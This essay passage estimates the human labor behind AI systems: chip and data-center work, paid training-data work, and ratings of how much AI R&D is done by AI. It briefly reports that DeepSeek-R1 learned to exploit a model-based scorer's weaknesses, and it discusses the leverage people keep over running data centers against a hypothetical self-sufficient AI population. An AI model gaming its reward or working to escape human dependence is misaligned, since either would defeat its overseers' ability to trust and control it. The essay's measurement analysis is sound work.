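These figures allow a very rough estimate for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of that year totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents of compute and that the world's stock tripled during the year, which implies that about 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025.

The next step is to estimate how many people at the four companies worked on AI chips. Data centers brought in 91% of NVIDIA's revenue in its latest fiscal quarter, so 90% of its staff is a reasonable guess. At TSMC, the share of staff is probably no higher than 58%, the share of revenue from high-performance computing. The other limits in the table are assumptions.

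| Company | Share of staff assigned to AI chips | People |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 90% | 38,000 |
| TSMC | 20% to 58% | 18,000 to 53,000 |
| SK hynix | one-third to two-thirds | 11,500 to 23,000 |
| ASML | 20% to 50% | 9,000 to 22,000 |

The four companies' total is between 76,000 and 136,000 people. At 2,000 hours each, they put 11 to 20 hours of work into each H100-equivalent. TSMC contributes between about a fifth and a half of this labor, so at least half would remain even if TSMC had no staff. The two-industry example showed the same pattern.

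The estimate leaves out many workers, including those at other memory makers and ASML's 5,100 suppliers, Broadcom's chip designers, and the people who assemble servers and cooling systems. If counting them multiplies the labor by two to five, which is a guess, each H100-equivalent takes roughly 20 to 100 hours of labor to produce.

Spending on AI chips provides a weak check on the estimate of 20 to 100 hours of labor per H100-equivalent. Finejin's *SK hynix determined to defend lead through talent and HBM investment* cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that AI chips made up nearly a third of the $793 billion in semiconductor sales in 2025. That is about $20,000 per H100-equivalent, so 20 to 100 hours would be one to five hours per $1,000. The four companies' direct labor ranges from 0.4 to 2.4 hours per $1,000, and totals that include suppliers should be higher, so the labor estimate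 is at least plausible.

If a chip lasts five years, its manufacture accounts for 4 to 20 hours per year of use. Buildings and electricity come on top. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centers with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each. For the labor behind that capacity, the estimate uses round assumptions instead of counts from a real site:

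- Crews need 10,000 worker-years to build a one-gigawatt data center and its power supply, which last 20 years. This adds about 1.1 hours per H100-equivalent per year.
- A staff of 500 runs the site and its power supply. This adds another 1.1 hours.

Supplying one H100-equivalent for a year takes an estimated 6 to 22 hours of human work. Tripling the number of construction workers in the estimate would add only about two hours. Most of the range comes from the guess about missing suppliers, so better supplier data would improve the estimate more than an exact count of builders would.

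A company's share of this labor can be estimated from the amount of compute it uses. If OpenAI had devoted half of its chips to a single AI generation for six months, the embodied labor would be between 2.6 million and 9.4 million hours, or 1,300 to 4,700 people working for a year. The half is an assumption, and finding the real figure would require the company's internal records. These people are spread across thousands of firms, so very few of them would know that they had worked on the model.

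### What the available data miss

Official statistics cover whole industries, but they classify workplaces by their main product. The US category for semiconductor factories also includes makers of solar cells and LEDs. A firm like NVIDIA, which designs chips and pays others to make them, may be listed under wholesale trade or engineering. So a rise in reported US semiconductor employment could come from a new AI chip factory, a new solar cell factory or a reclassified company.

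The statistics also arrive late. The detailed US tables of purchases between industries rely on an economic census held every five years, and statisticians need several more years to process it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a three-year-old table describes an industry that sold about one-sixteenth as much compute.

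Company reports are more recent but count workers who make AI chips together with those who make other products. Samsung's total of 259,149 employees for 2025, for example, includes the people who make its phones, televisions and household appliances as well as its memory chips. The usual remedy is to assign staff to each product in proportion to its revenue, but this fails when one product earns much more per hour of work than another.

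Workers at foreign suppliers are the hardest to count. US employment statistics include TSMC's staff in Arizona but miss its far larger staff in Taiwan, nearly everyone at SK hynix and most of ASML's workforce. Analysts often fill the gap by assuming that an imported part took as much labor to make as the same part would at home. If the part comes from a country with lower wages and less machinery, this estimate could be several times too low. International tables trace purchases across borders, but they tend to combine chips with computers, phones and measuring instruments.

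The people who make the materials used in chip factories are also hard to count. TSMC's annual report lists its main suppliers of raw wafers, chemicals, gases and other materials only as "A Company" to "Y Company", so an outsider can see how much TSMC spends on materials but can't look up how many people made them.

### What machines do in 2026

In the most advanced chip factories, machines already carry the wafers. TSMC is extending its automated handling system to link separate factory areas. It has also developed a new carrier so the system can serve its packaging plants, where workers and machines join finished chips to memory. AI software schedules which wafers go to which machine next. Machine learning also helps inspect wafers for defects, adjust the manufacturing process and detect failing equipment.

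TSMC still employs almost 25,000 technicians and nearly twice as many professionals. Its experts use wearable devices to work with colleagues remotely. Cotra imagined a similar arrangement for unskilled workers, but with AI as the expert. TSMC's staff spent an average of 90 hours in training in 2025, or about 4.5% of a 2,000-hour year. If much of a factory's knowledge is in its employees' heads, as Lee argues, those hours are part of the labor needed to keep the factory running.

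Chip design has changed faster. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, its first chip for running finished models, and said it had taken nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished design to the factory. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI explored possible designs, shortened the cycle of measuring and checking them, and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis based on a visit to OpenAI's laboratory, report the company's figures for the space saved, which were 8% in one type of processing unit and 10% in another.

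Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for a chip like Jalapeño at a year and a half to two years, compared with the nine months OpenAI reports. Shan and colleagues, however, count about 16 months, because they date the start of the work to mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Tom's Hardware also points out that Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on the chip, saves time by reusing circuitry from earlier designs. OpenAI's two announcements don't include the number of engineers, and a large team can finish sooner than a small one and still work more hours. Jalapeño is therefore good evidence that AI helps with chip design, but it can't show how much labor AI saves.

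The evidence is clearer for kernels, the low-level programs that make a chip run a particular model quickly. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by its human experts. Shan and colleagues found that people took part in the early kernel work, but that a later internal version of Codex wrote efficient kernels without the kernel engineers intervening. A company would otherwise have to repeat this skilled work for each new family of models.

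At a much smaller scale, one person can now direct the whole design. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chip that its designer took from empty files to tape-out by directing AI agents over five weeks of evenings and weekends in the summer of 2026. The project included formal proofs about each layer, from the application down to the silicon. Earlier systems with comparable proofs took expert teams years to build. The chip is far simpler than an AI processor, and people at a factory still had to make it, in a shared manufacturing run for small designs. Jalapeño also depends on factories, which TSMC runs.

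Physical work on equipment shows much less sign of a decline. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose by 26% in 2025, to €8.2 billion, faster than its total revenue. This figure reflects price rises and paid upgrades, so it doesn't measure repair hours, but it suggests that the amount of work grows as more machines are installed. Software that detects a failing part can spare technicians unnecessary visits, but someone still has to replace the part. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral and plans to explore uses of AI in its products, research and operations. This may reduce office and engineering work before it affects assembly.

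Construction still needs people in many trades. NVIDIA's sustainability report lists electricians, plumbers, steelworkers and network technicians among those in demand, but gives no number of jobs. Installation has become faster. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put newly delivered hardware into service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Practice, better-prepared buildings and larger crews could each explain the speedup, but larger crews would not reduce the total labor needed.

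Some power generation is moving onto data center sites. Shan and colleagues explain that grid connections take much longer than installing chips, so companies build gas turbines next to their data centers, as xAI has done at Colossus 2 in Memphis. The workers who run the turbines may then be counted as data center staff instead of utility staff. Staff per site would then rise even if supplying the power took the same number of people. Counting labor per unit of electricity, regardless of who employs the workers, avoids this problem.

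A useful measure for robots inside data centers would be the share of repairs completed without a person on site. Operators could calculate it from maintenance logs that record each fault and who or what fixed it. They would also have to count the faults that need no immediate repair. OpenAI built spare capacity into Jalapeño's server trays, which may let a system keep working after a part fails, so a technician can fix several faults in one visit. This would reduce technicians' hours even without robots, but technicians would still have to visit. Lee's doubts about robot hands apply most directly to the remaining work, such as freeing a stuck connector or finding a leak in a cooling pipe.

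This maintenance accounts for only about one hour out of 6 to 22 in the estimate above, but it gives people more immediate leverage than manufacturing does. Most of the labor behind a working chip has already been done and can't be withdrawn. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep running for years, as long as people kept the cooling and electricity going. The same chips might stop within days or weeks if the data center and power plant staff walked out. A self-sufficient AI population would have to replace both groups of workers, but it would need to replace the data center and power plant staff first.

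## Counting the people who make training data

If everyone who makes training data stopped work tomorrow, existing models would keep running, but later models would be worse to the extent that they needed new human work. Models learn both from text that people wrote years ago and from work that companies commission. A useful count separates these sources, because the old text can be reused without any further writing.

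### Old text and new work

| Human input | What people do | Is it new labor for each generation? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text | Write books, web pages and code for their own reasons | Mostly no, apart from collecting and cleaning it |
| Labels and rankings | Judge a model's answers | Mostly yes, because they judge the current model |
| Worked answers | Write out how an expert would do a task | Partly, since a company can reuse old ones |
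| Practice tasks and automatic graders | Set problems and build software that scores attempts | Partly, since a task is useful until models master it |

Existing text is by far the largest input. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. Even at low wages, it would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour, 5.5 million people working full time would need a year to write them.

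Nobody has to write existing web pages again to train a new model. Unlike a chip, a web page doesn't wear out, so dividing the hours spent writing it among all the models trained on it would assign almost no labor to each. It is more informative to report old text as a stock and count only what people have added since the last generation as new labor.

### From rankings to automatic checks

Paid labelers used to do most of the work of turning a base model into a useful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward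 model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Its predictions served as the score in a final round of training on 31,000 prompts that nobody had to label.

The reward model made the contractors' judgment reusable because it could score any number of answers without more human labor. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal values) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But a reward model trained on an old model's answers may score a new model's answers inaccurately, so developers using this method collect fresh rankings as the model improves. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, which are also new human input but don't appear in payroll records.

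Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced part of the ranking work. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, and the model used them to criticize and revise its own answers. A model also labeled which answers were less harmful. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The researchers thought a later version might do without those too, though their stated aim was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it altogether.

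*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any worked examples, using problems whose answers software can check. The model produced 16 answers to each question. Software compared the final result with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, the software scored about 5.3 million answers, and no person graded any of them. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

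R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built the finished model, R1, in more stages. It began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After a round of automatically checked training, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek had the model write 600,000 reasoning examples and kept only correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, some written by the V3 model. V3 also provided the preferences, judging each of 66,000 pairs of answers four times.

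Model-written text therefore made up at least 75% of the examples at this stage. DeepSeek did not deliberately include any in pre-training, although some of the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. If the 800,000 later examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they came to 8 billion tokens, equal to about 0.05% of the tokens used to pre-train V3. A headline saying that "most training data is now synthetic" could therefore be accurate for one stage of training but far from accurate for a model's training data overall.

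DeepSeek is unusual in publishing such counts. Hardly any public information exists about the labor behind the newer practice environments. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that the team at Deeptune, a startup his data company Mercor acquired in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which agents can practice. Outsiders can't convert this into hours without the size of the team, and they don't know how many model generations will practice in the same applications.

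### Training with and without the data

Data is one of the few stages where a company can estimate removal loss without taking workers off the job. It can train the same base model once with the human data and once without, then compare the results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 come close to such a pair. Both started from V3's base model, but only R1 had readable examples, writing samples and preference training.

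| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | Loss without the extra stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 | −6% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 | 44% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 | 72% |

The extra stages made little difference in mathematics, and R1-Zero did better on the science questions without them, but they greatly improved performance on instructions and open-ended requests. R1-Zero's losses on those tasks overstate the contribution of new human work, because models produced much of the added data. They also leave out the human text used to train the base model and the work of supplying the questions and solutions R1-Zero practiced on. A cleaner experiment would remove only the data that people made for that generation.

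### The human data industry in 2026

The market for human data has grown very fast despite automatic checking, because software can't check most professional work the way it can check whether a program runs. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that AI companies responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their own fields, at a total cost of billions of dollars.

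One of those professionals, a writer who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote ideal answers and then listed everything that made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

Hourly pay varies widely. The advertisement Katya answered offered $45 or more, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400. Surge AI, another supplier, pays between $20 and $500, according to a news report reproduced by AI Compendium (2025). A million dollars buys 50,000 hours of work at $20 and 2,500 at $400, so a shift from general annotators to specialists can raise spending while hours fall.

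The largest suppliers are private companies, and the figures for them vary in quality. Mercor's revenue in the table below is an estimate by the investment research firm Sacra. Handshake's revenue figure comes from people familiar with its finances who spoke to The Information, and Scale AI gave its own figure to Forbes for *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Surge's figures are the weakest because they come from aitrainer.work, a jobs site that relies on private-market trackers.

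| Supplier | Revenue | People doing data work |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, at October 2026's rate | about 30,000 a week |
| Surge AI | over $1.4 billion a year, at early 2026's rate | about 50,000 contractors |
| Handshake (AI training only) | nearly $1 billion a year, at a 2026 rate | not published |
| Scale AI | just under $1 billion in 2025 | over 700,000 graduates, by its own claim |

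Turing, which also hires professionals to train models, was valued at $2.2 billion, compared with $25 billion for Surge, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Valuations are weak evidence of how much labor a company uses, because they reflect the profits investors expect.

The headcounts aren't comparable. Scale's 700,000 appears to be a pool of people it can call on, and Mercor's equivalent is the five million experts that Foody counts in its network. If 30,000 of those experts work in a given week, they make up 0.6% of the network.

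Mercor's accounts allow a better estimate. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes financial documents seen by The Information, which put the company's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, with 91% coming from makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, or roughly $410 million over the six months, according to a Chinese summary of the documents by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. If average pay was between $45 and $100 an hour, a guess based on the advertised rates, that money bought 4.1 to 9.1 million hours of work. This is enough to employ 4,100 to 9,100 people full-time over the six months, or 30,000 people for 5 to 12 hours a week each.

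The figure of 30,000 may be out of date. Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* reports that Mercor already had over 30,000 contractors when it was valued at $10 billion in October 2025. By the first half of 2026, its payments had risen to an average of about $2.3 million a day. Either each contractor was earning about 50% more, or the number of contractors had grown and the 30,000 figure had not been updated.

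If Surge and Handshake also pay workers two-thirds of their revenue, the three companies pay for 36 to 80 million hours a year at the latest rates, the equivalent of 18,000 to 40,000 full-time workers. The four chip companies in the previous estimate had 76,000 to 136,000 people working on AI chips. Data work therefore employs fewer people than chip production, but the number is not trivial, even before adding Scale, smaller suppliers and the AI companies' own annotators.

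Job cuts at individual suppliers are poor evidence of falling demand. Scale laid off about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, as CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta's $14.8B Investment* reports. A month earlier, Meta had bought 49% of the company, which gave Meta's rivals a good reason to take their data elsewhere. Scale then moved its investment from labeling to building AI applications for large organizations, so its revenue growth isn't evidence of growth in data work. In July 2026, it hired a former Google Cloud executive as CEO, which Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) describes as a sign of the same change.

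Individual projects start and end even faster. Mercor abruptly closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 labelers at its peak, but offered them other work, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Counting the closure as 5,000 lost jobs would be wrong if most of the labelers moved to another project. Katya's project ended within days of her joining it, and a few days later Mercor offered her another, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users.

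### One dataset and four measures

Suppose a company pays experts to write 1,000 tasks. Each task takes five hours to write, at $100 an hour, and is 2,000 tokens long. A model then uses the tasks as patterns for a million new examples averaging 8,000 tokens. It writes four candidates for every one that passes an automatic check, so it produces 32 billion tokens, at a cost of $10 per million. Each copy of the model writes 100 tokens a second.

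| Measure | People | Model | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, counting the model's running time | 5,000 | 89,000 | 5% |
| Hours, counting what a person would need | 5,000 | 5 million | 0.1% |
| Spending | $500,000 | $320,000 | 61% |
| Number of examples | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Training tokens | 2 million | 8 billion | 0.025% |

The human share ranges from 0.025% to 61%, although every row describes the same dataset. If the company generated two million examples instead of one million, the human share of examples would halve even if people worked the same number of hours. If the price of running the model fell by 90%, the human share of spending would rise to 94%. Both changes could easily happen in the same year, and two analysts using different measures would then report opposite trends.

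The best single figure for how much human labor a generation needs is the number of hours people worked, here 5,000. It doesn't depend on how many examples a model generates or on the price of compute. Spending is a useful check on it if average pay is known. Shares of examples and tokens describe what the new model is trained on, which matters for other reasons, such as whether it picks up another model's mistakes.

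The company should also report when the experts worked the 5,000 hours. If it reuses their tasks for its next model, that model needs no new hours from them but still depends on what they wrote. Publishing new and reused hours separately would keep readers from mistaking the reuse for automation.

### Who supplies the standards

In the invented dataset, people wrote one example in a thousand, but the other 999 follow patterns that people set. People may therefore remain important for setting standards long after they stop writing much of the text. A standard can be a set of principles, a list of criteria, a known answer or a program that scores attempts.

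Mathematics and programming need the least human labor, because a proof checker or a test suite can keep applying a standard indefinitely. Writing is harder to score automatically. Guo and colleagues found that when a model supplied the score, R1 learned over long training to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, so they used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They had people annotate examples for tasks that had no dependable score.

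Foody argues that the need for people will grow, because a model has to learn how each profession does its work and what each company considers acceptable. He has a financial interest in this view because he sells human expertise, but his point about companies is hard to dismiss. A bank sets its own lending policy, so a model can't deduce it from first principles. But the model might learn the policy from existing documents or by watching employees, without anyone being paid to write training examples.

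The disagreement is about whether models can judge open-ended work well enough to train other models on it. A developer could test this by having new groups of experts grade samples at intervals during training. If the model's grades keep matching the experts', even after long training to score well on the model's grades, the developer needs few experts. If the grades diverge, the developer has to keep paying for human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues ran a simple version of this check in 2022 and found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

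Agreement with experts doesn't establish whose standards are being used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of its labelers and researchers, not human values in general. A few people writing principles can now influence more of a model's behavior than 40 contractors did by ranking answers. This would appear as a fall in human labor if only hours were counted, so reports should also give the number of people who write or approve the standards.

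### Hours that no one reports

Subcontracting hides much of the work. Katya found Mercor through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, and her managers referred to the AI company only as "the client". She didn't know which model she was training, and the client may know how much it paid but not how many people did the work. The arrangement is old. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) notes that OpenAI found the InstructGPT labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, but OpenAI also published how many there were.

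Counting only a supplier's own payroll can be just as misleading. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, or running AI models, as on employee salaries, which makes the human share of those two costs 25%. But salaries exclude payments to contractors, who receive two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. If salaries and inference together fit within the remaining third, including the contractors raises the human share to at least 75%.

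Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, so it probably has records of how long each task took. These logs could undercount the hours if people work without pay, and an estimate based on payments to contractors would miss any unpaid hours. The lawyer Glenn Danas has sued Surge, Mercor and Scale over working conditions and alleged wage theft.

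## Rating research tasks by how much AI does

Another way to find out what people still do in AI R&D is to list its tasks and rate how much of each one AI does. Pay records can show when a data supplier's workers have less to do, because they are paid for the hours or tasks they complete. But a researcher at a frontier AI company earns the same salary whether agents write all the code or none of it, so pay records can't show how much of that work AI does.

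Economists usually study automation task by task. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 US occupations. Its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which lists 15 tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why these tasks are too broad for rating how much of the work AI does. The first task, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers both an engineer who restarts a crashed training run and a manager who decides what the next model should be good at. An agent might do nearly all of the engineer's work and none of the manager's, so no single rating could describe both.

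Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, had already started on a better list by interviewing eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Their tasks fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The researchers thought AI could fairly easily take over debugging, which is easy to check, and monitoring training runs, which is often repetitive. They expected interpreting results and choosing a research direction to be harder to automate. Choosing a direction took little of their time but mattered a great deal to a project's success, which makes it hard to combine the ratings into a total.

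### Epoch AI's six phases and six levels

In June 2026, three Epoch AI researchers published a list of more than sixty tasks, which they had drawn up from earlier studies and their own brainstorming. It has six phases, which OpenAI summarizes roughly as follows:

- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
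- **Run** training and tests, and keep the hardware and the finished models working.
- **Analyze** experiments, models, deployments and outside research.
- **Communicate** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each phase has subcategories. "Run", for example, consists of monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the service reliable for users. The researchers considered sorting tasks by pre-training, post-training and inference instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times. They split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times.

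They then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table below paraphrases their definitions and illustrates each level with an invented example about monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI does | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts and reads the error logs |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but people work as before | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
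| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that flags unusual readings, and the engineer investigates each one |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | An agent traces a problem to a faulty chip and drafts a fix, and the engineer decides whether to use it |
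| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight, and approves the restarts it proposes |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent repairs and restarts the run, and the engineer may read about it the next morning |

If an agent handles four out of five problems by itself and an engineer has to deal with the rest, Level 5 is too high a rating for the task.

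The scale measures what AI contributes, which is only indirectly related to how much work people do. A simple script without AI can restart a crashed run and save an engineer a night of work, but the task would still be at level 0. At level 4, approval might take a person a minute or an afternoon. The removal loss could still be 100%, because the agent stops when nobody is there to approve its work.

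Averaging the levels is risky because the steps between them are unequal. If one company has every task at level 4, and another has half its tasks at level 3 and half at level 5, both average 4. But people at the first company approve all the work, while half the work at the second goes ahead with hardly any human involvement. A company should publish the share of work at each level.

### What Anthropic's 26% means

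On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its compute. It also includes Anthropic's own figures. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, and more than 90% of the work was at or above the "collaborates" level, according to 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026).

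If these words have the meanings Epoch AI gave them, the two figures imply that at least 64% of the work was at level 3 and less than 10% was at levels 0 to 2.

The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, rightly puts "leads" in quotation marks. People still supervise and approve the work that AI leads, so 26% is not the share of research that would continue without them. People direct the other 74% of the work, but they carry out a much smaller share themselves.

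The 26% is also sensitive to small differences in judgment, because most of the work was rated level 3 ("collaborates"), just below level 4 ("leads"). The share led by Claude would rise to about 32% if a tenth of the level-3 work were rated 4, and fall to just under 20% if a quarter of the AI-led work were rated 3. A change of a few percentage points between two reports could therefore come from differences in rating alone.

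The 90% figure can rise by less than ten points, so it will be of little use for tracking further change. Future reports will be more informative if they separate level 4 from level 5, because human approval ends at level 5. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow frontier development, so a later fall in the AI-led share wouldn't necessarily mean that Claude had become less capable.

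### One set of ratings and four human shares

To get one percentage for a whole company, someone has to decide how much each task counts. The choice can matter more than the ratings. Here is an invented project with five tasks, in which both columns of hours count only people's time:

| Task | Level | Hours before AI | Hours now | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose experiments | 2 | 5 | 8 | 40% |
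| Write code | 4 | 50 | 10 | 15% |
| Monitor runs | 4 | 20 | 4 | 10% |
| Interpret results | 3 | 15 | 14 | 30% |
| Write progress reports | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| **Total** | | **100** | **40** | **100%** |

Choosing experiments takes longer than it used to, because cheap code has made more of them possible. If levels 4 and 5 count as AI-led and everything below as human-led, the four ways of weighting the tasks give these results:

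| Weight | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60% | 40% |
| Hours before AI | 80% | 20% |
| Hours now | 45% | 55% |
| Importance | 30% | 70% |

A company could accurately report that AI leads either 80% or 30% of the same research project. It could choose the higher figure to look highly automated or the lower one to reassure a regulator.

Counting tasks equally is the simplest method, but the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Epoch AI's researchers say they divided tasks more finely where the work needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do such work. This makes sense for spotting change early, but it gives judgment more weight in a simple count. If "choose experiments" were split into four tasks, all at level 2, the human-led share in the example would rise from 40% to 63%.

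Weighting tasks by the hours they took before AI shows how much of the old job has been automated. These weights stay fixed, so years can be compared, and they correspond to the fraction p in Amdahl's law. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them now shows where people's attention goes, which is more useful for judging oversight but a poor guide to progress in automation. If better agents cut the human time spent on code from ten hours to five, the human-led share would rise from 55% to 63%, because total hours would fall while hours on human-led tasks stayed the same.

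Weighting tasks by importance comes closest to what most readers want to know, but it is the hardest weighting to defend, because researchers who choose experiments may sincerely believe that choosing experiments matters most. One check would be to count how often each task caused a past project to fail, although this would miss important tasks that people have always done well.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in a January 2026 study of how Claude might affect occupations across the economy. Without the tasks Claude already performs, travel agents would be left with routine ticket purchases and payment collection, and property managers with contract negotiations. Two research teams where AI led 26% of the work could differ in the same way. One might have handed over its debugging and the other its planning, leaving their human researchers with very different amounts of control.

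The same study argues that success rates show more accurately which tasks AI might automate. In the example, AI leads tasks that used to take 80 hours. If its work on them is good enough only three-quarters of the time, it would be fairer to credit it with 60 of those hours.

The best solution is to publish the level and the hours for every task, so that readers can apply their own weights. If a company will publish only one trend, total human hours per project would be a better choice than any of the four percentages. In the example, these hours fell from 100 to 40, and measuring them didn't require deciding who was "leading". But projects also change in size, so this figure still needs a description of what the project produced.

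### What OpenAI's agents write

OpenAI sorted the tokens that its research organization's coding agents produced from January to August 2026 into the categories of Epoch AI's taxonomy, rather than asking people for ratings. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, the agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

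This pattern broadly matches what Owen's interviewees expected in 2024, that debugging and monitoring would be among the easier tasks to automate and planning among the harder ones. The planning figure is weak support, though, because plans are short.

Token counts also leave out the work people did alongside the agents, so they can't be used to calculate the human share. Even the shares of the agents' own output are easy to misread when every category is growing. Suppose agents write 80 million tokens of code and 20 million of everything else in January, then 240 million and 160 million in August. Code's share has fallen from 80% to 60%, but agents are writing three times as much code.

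OpenAI has better evidence that people are doing less of one task, helping researchers with technical problems. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

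Even here, the team that ended its sessions now spends the time improving other systems. People do less of the old task, but the company may employ just as many of them.

### Who assigns the levels

Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings "quite subjective". As outsiders, they have no product to promote, but they can't watch the work at a frontier AI company. Employees can, but they have reasons to rate AI's contribution too high, to make their company's product look good, or too low, to make themselves look necessary.

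METR (2026) described several of the difficulties in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the number of people asked and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

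That criticism concerned an earlier survey and doesn't automatically apply to the August figures. A list of sixty narrow tasks would address the coarse questions, and written definitions for each level should help with the framing. Neither would enlarge the sample or stop people from misjudging how much an agent helped them.

The informed people Owen interviewed disagreed widely. Two of the eight predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain description, which could have automated half or more of their work. Another thought a productivity gain of 20% to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the optimists have been closer so far. People should agree more about the present than about the future, but the range of these forecasts is wide enough that a handful of raters could give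 a misleading result.

A company could measure the problem by having two people rate each task separately and publishing how often they agree. It could also give raters a sample of real work sessions, including the agent's actions and the person's corrections, so they don't have to rely on memory. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests that outsiders write the survey they want companies to give their engineers. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several independent organizations. They would monitor measurements such as these, with access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams.

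### When the work outgrows the list

The commenter on Redwood Research's blog has a more basic objection, which is that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is close to useless as a measure because AI changes what work a company does. In 2024, a researcher might have run the three experiments that seemed most promising. With agents, the same researcher might run thirty, most of which nobody would have bothered to try before. AI may have done nearly all the work on the extra 27 without replacing anyone.

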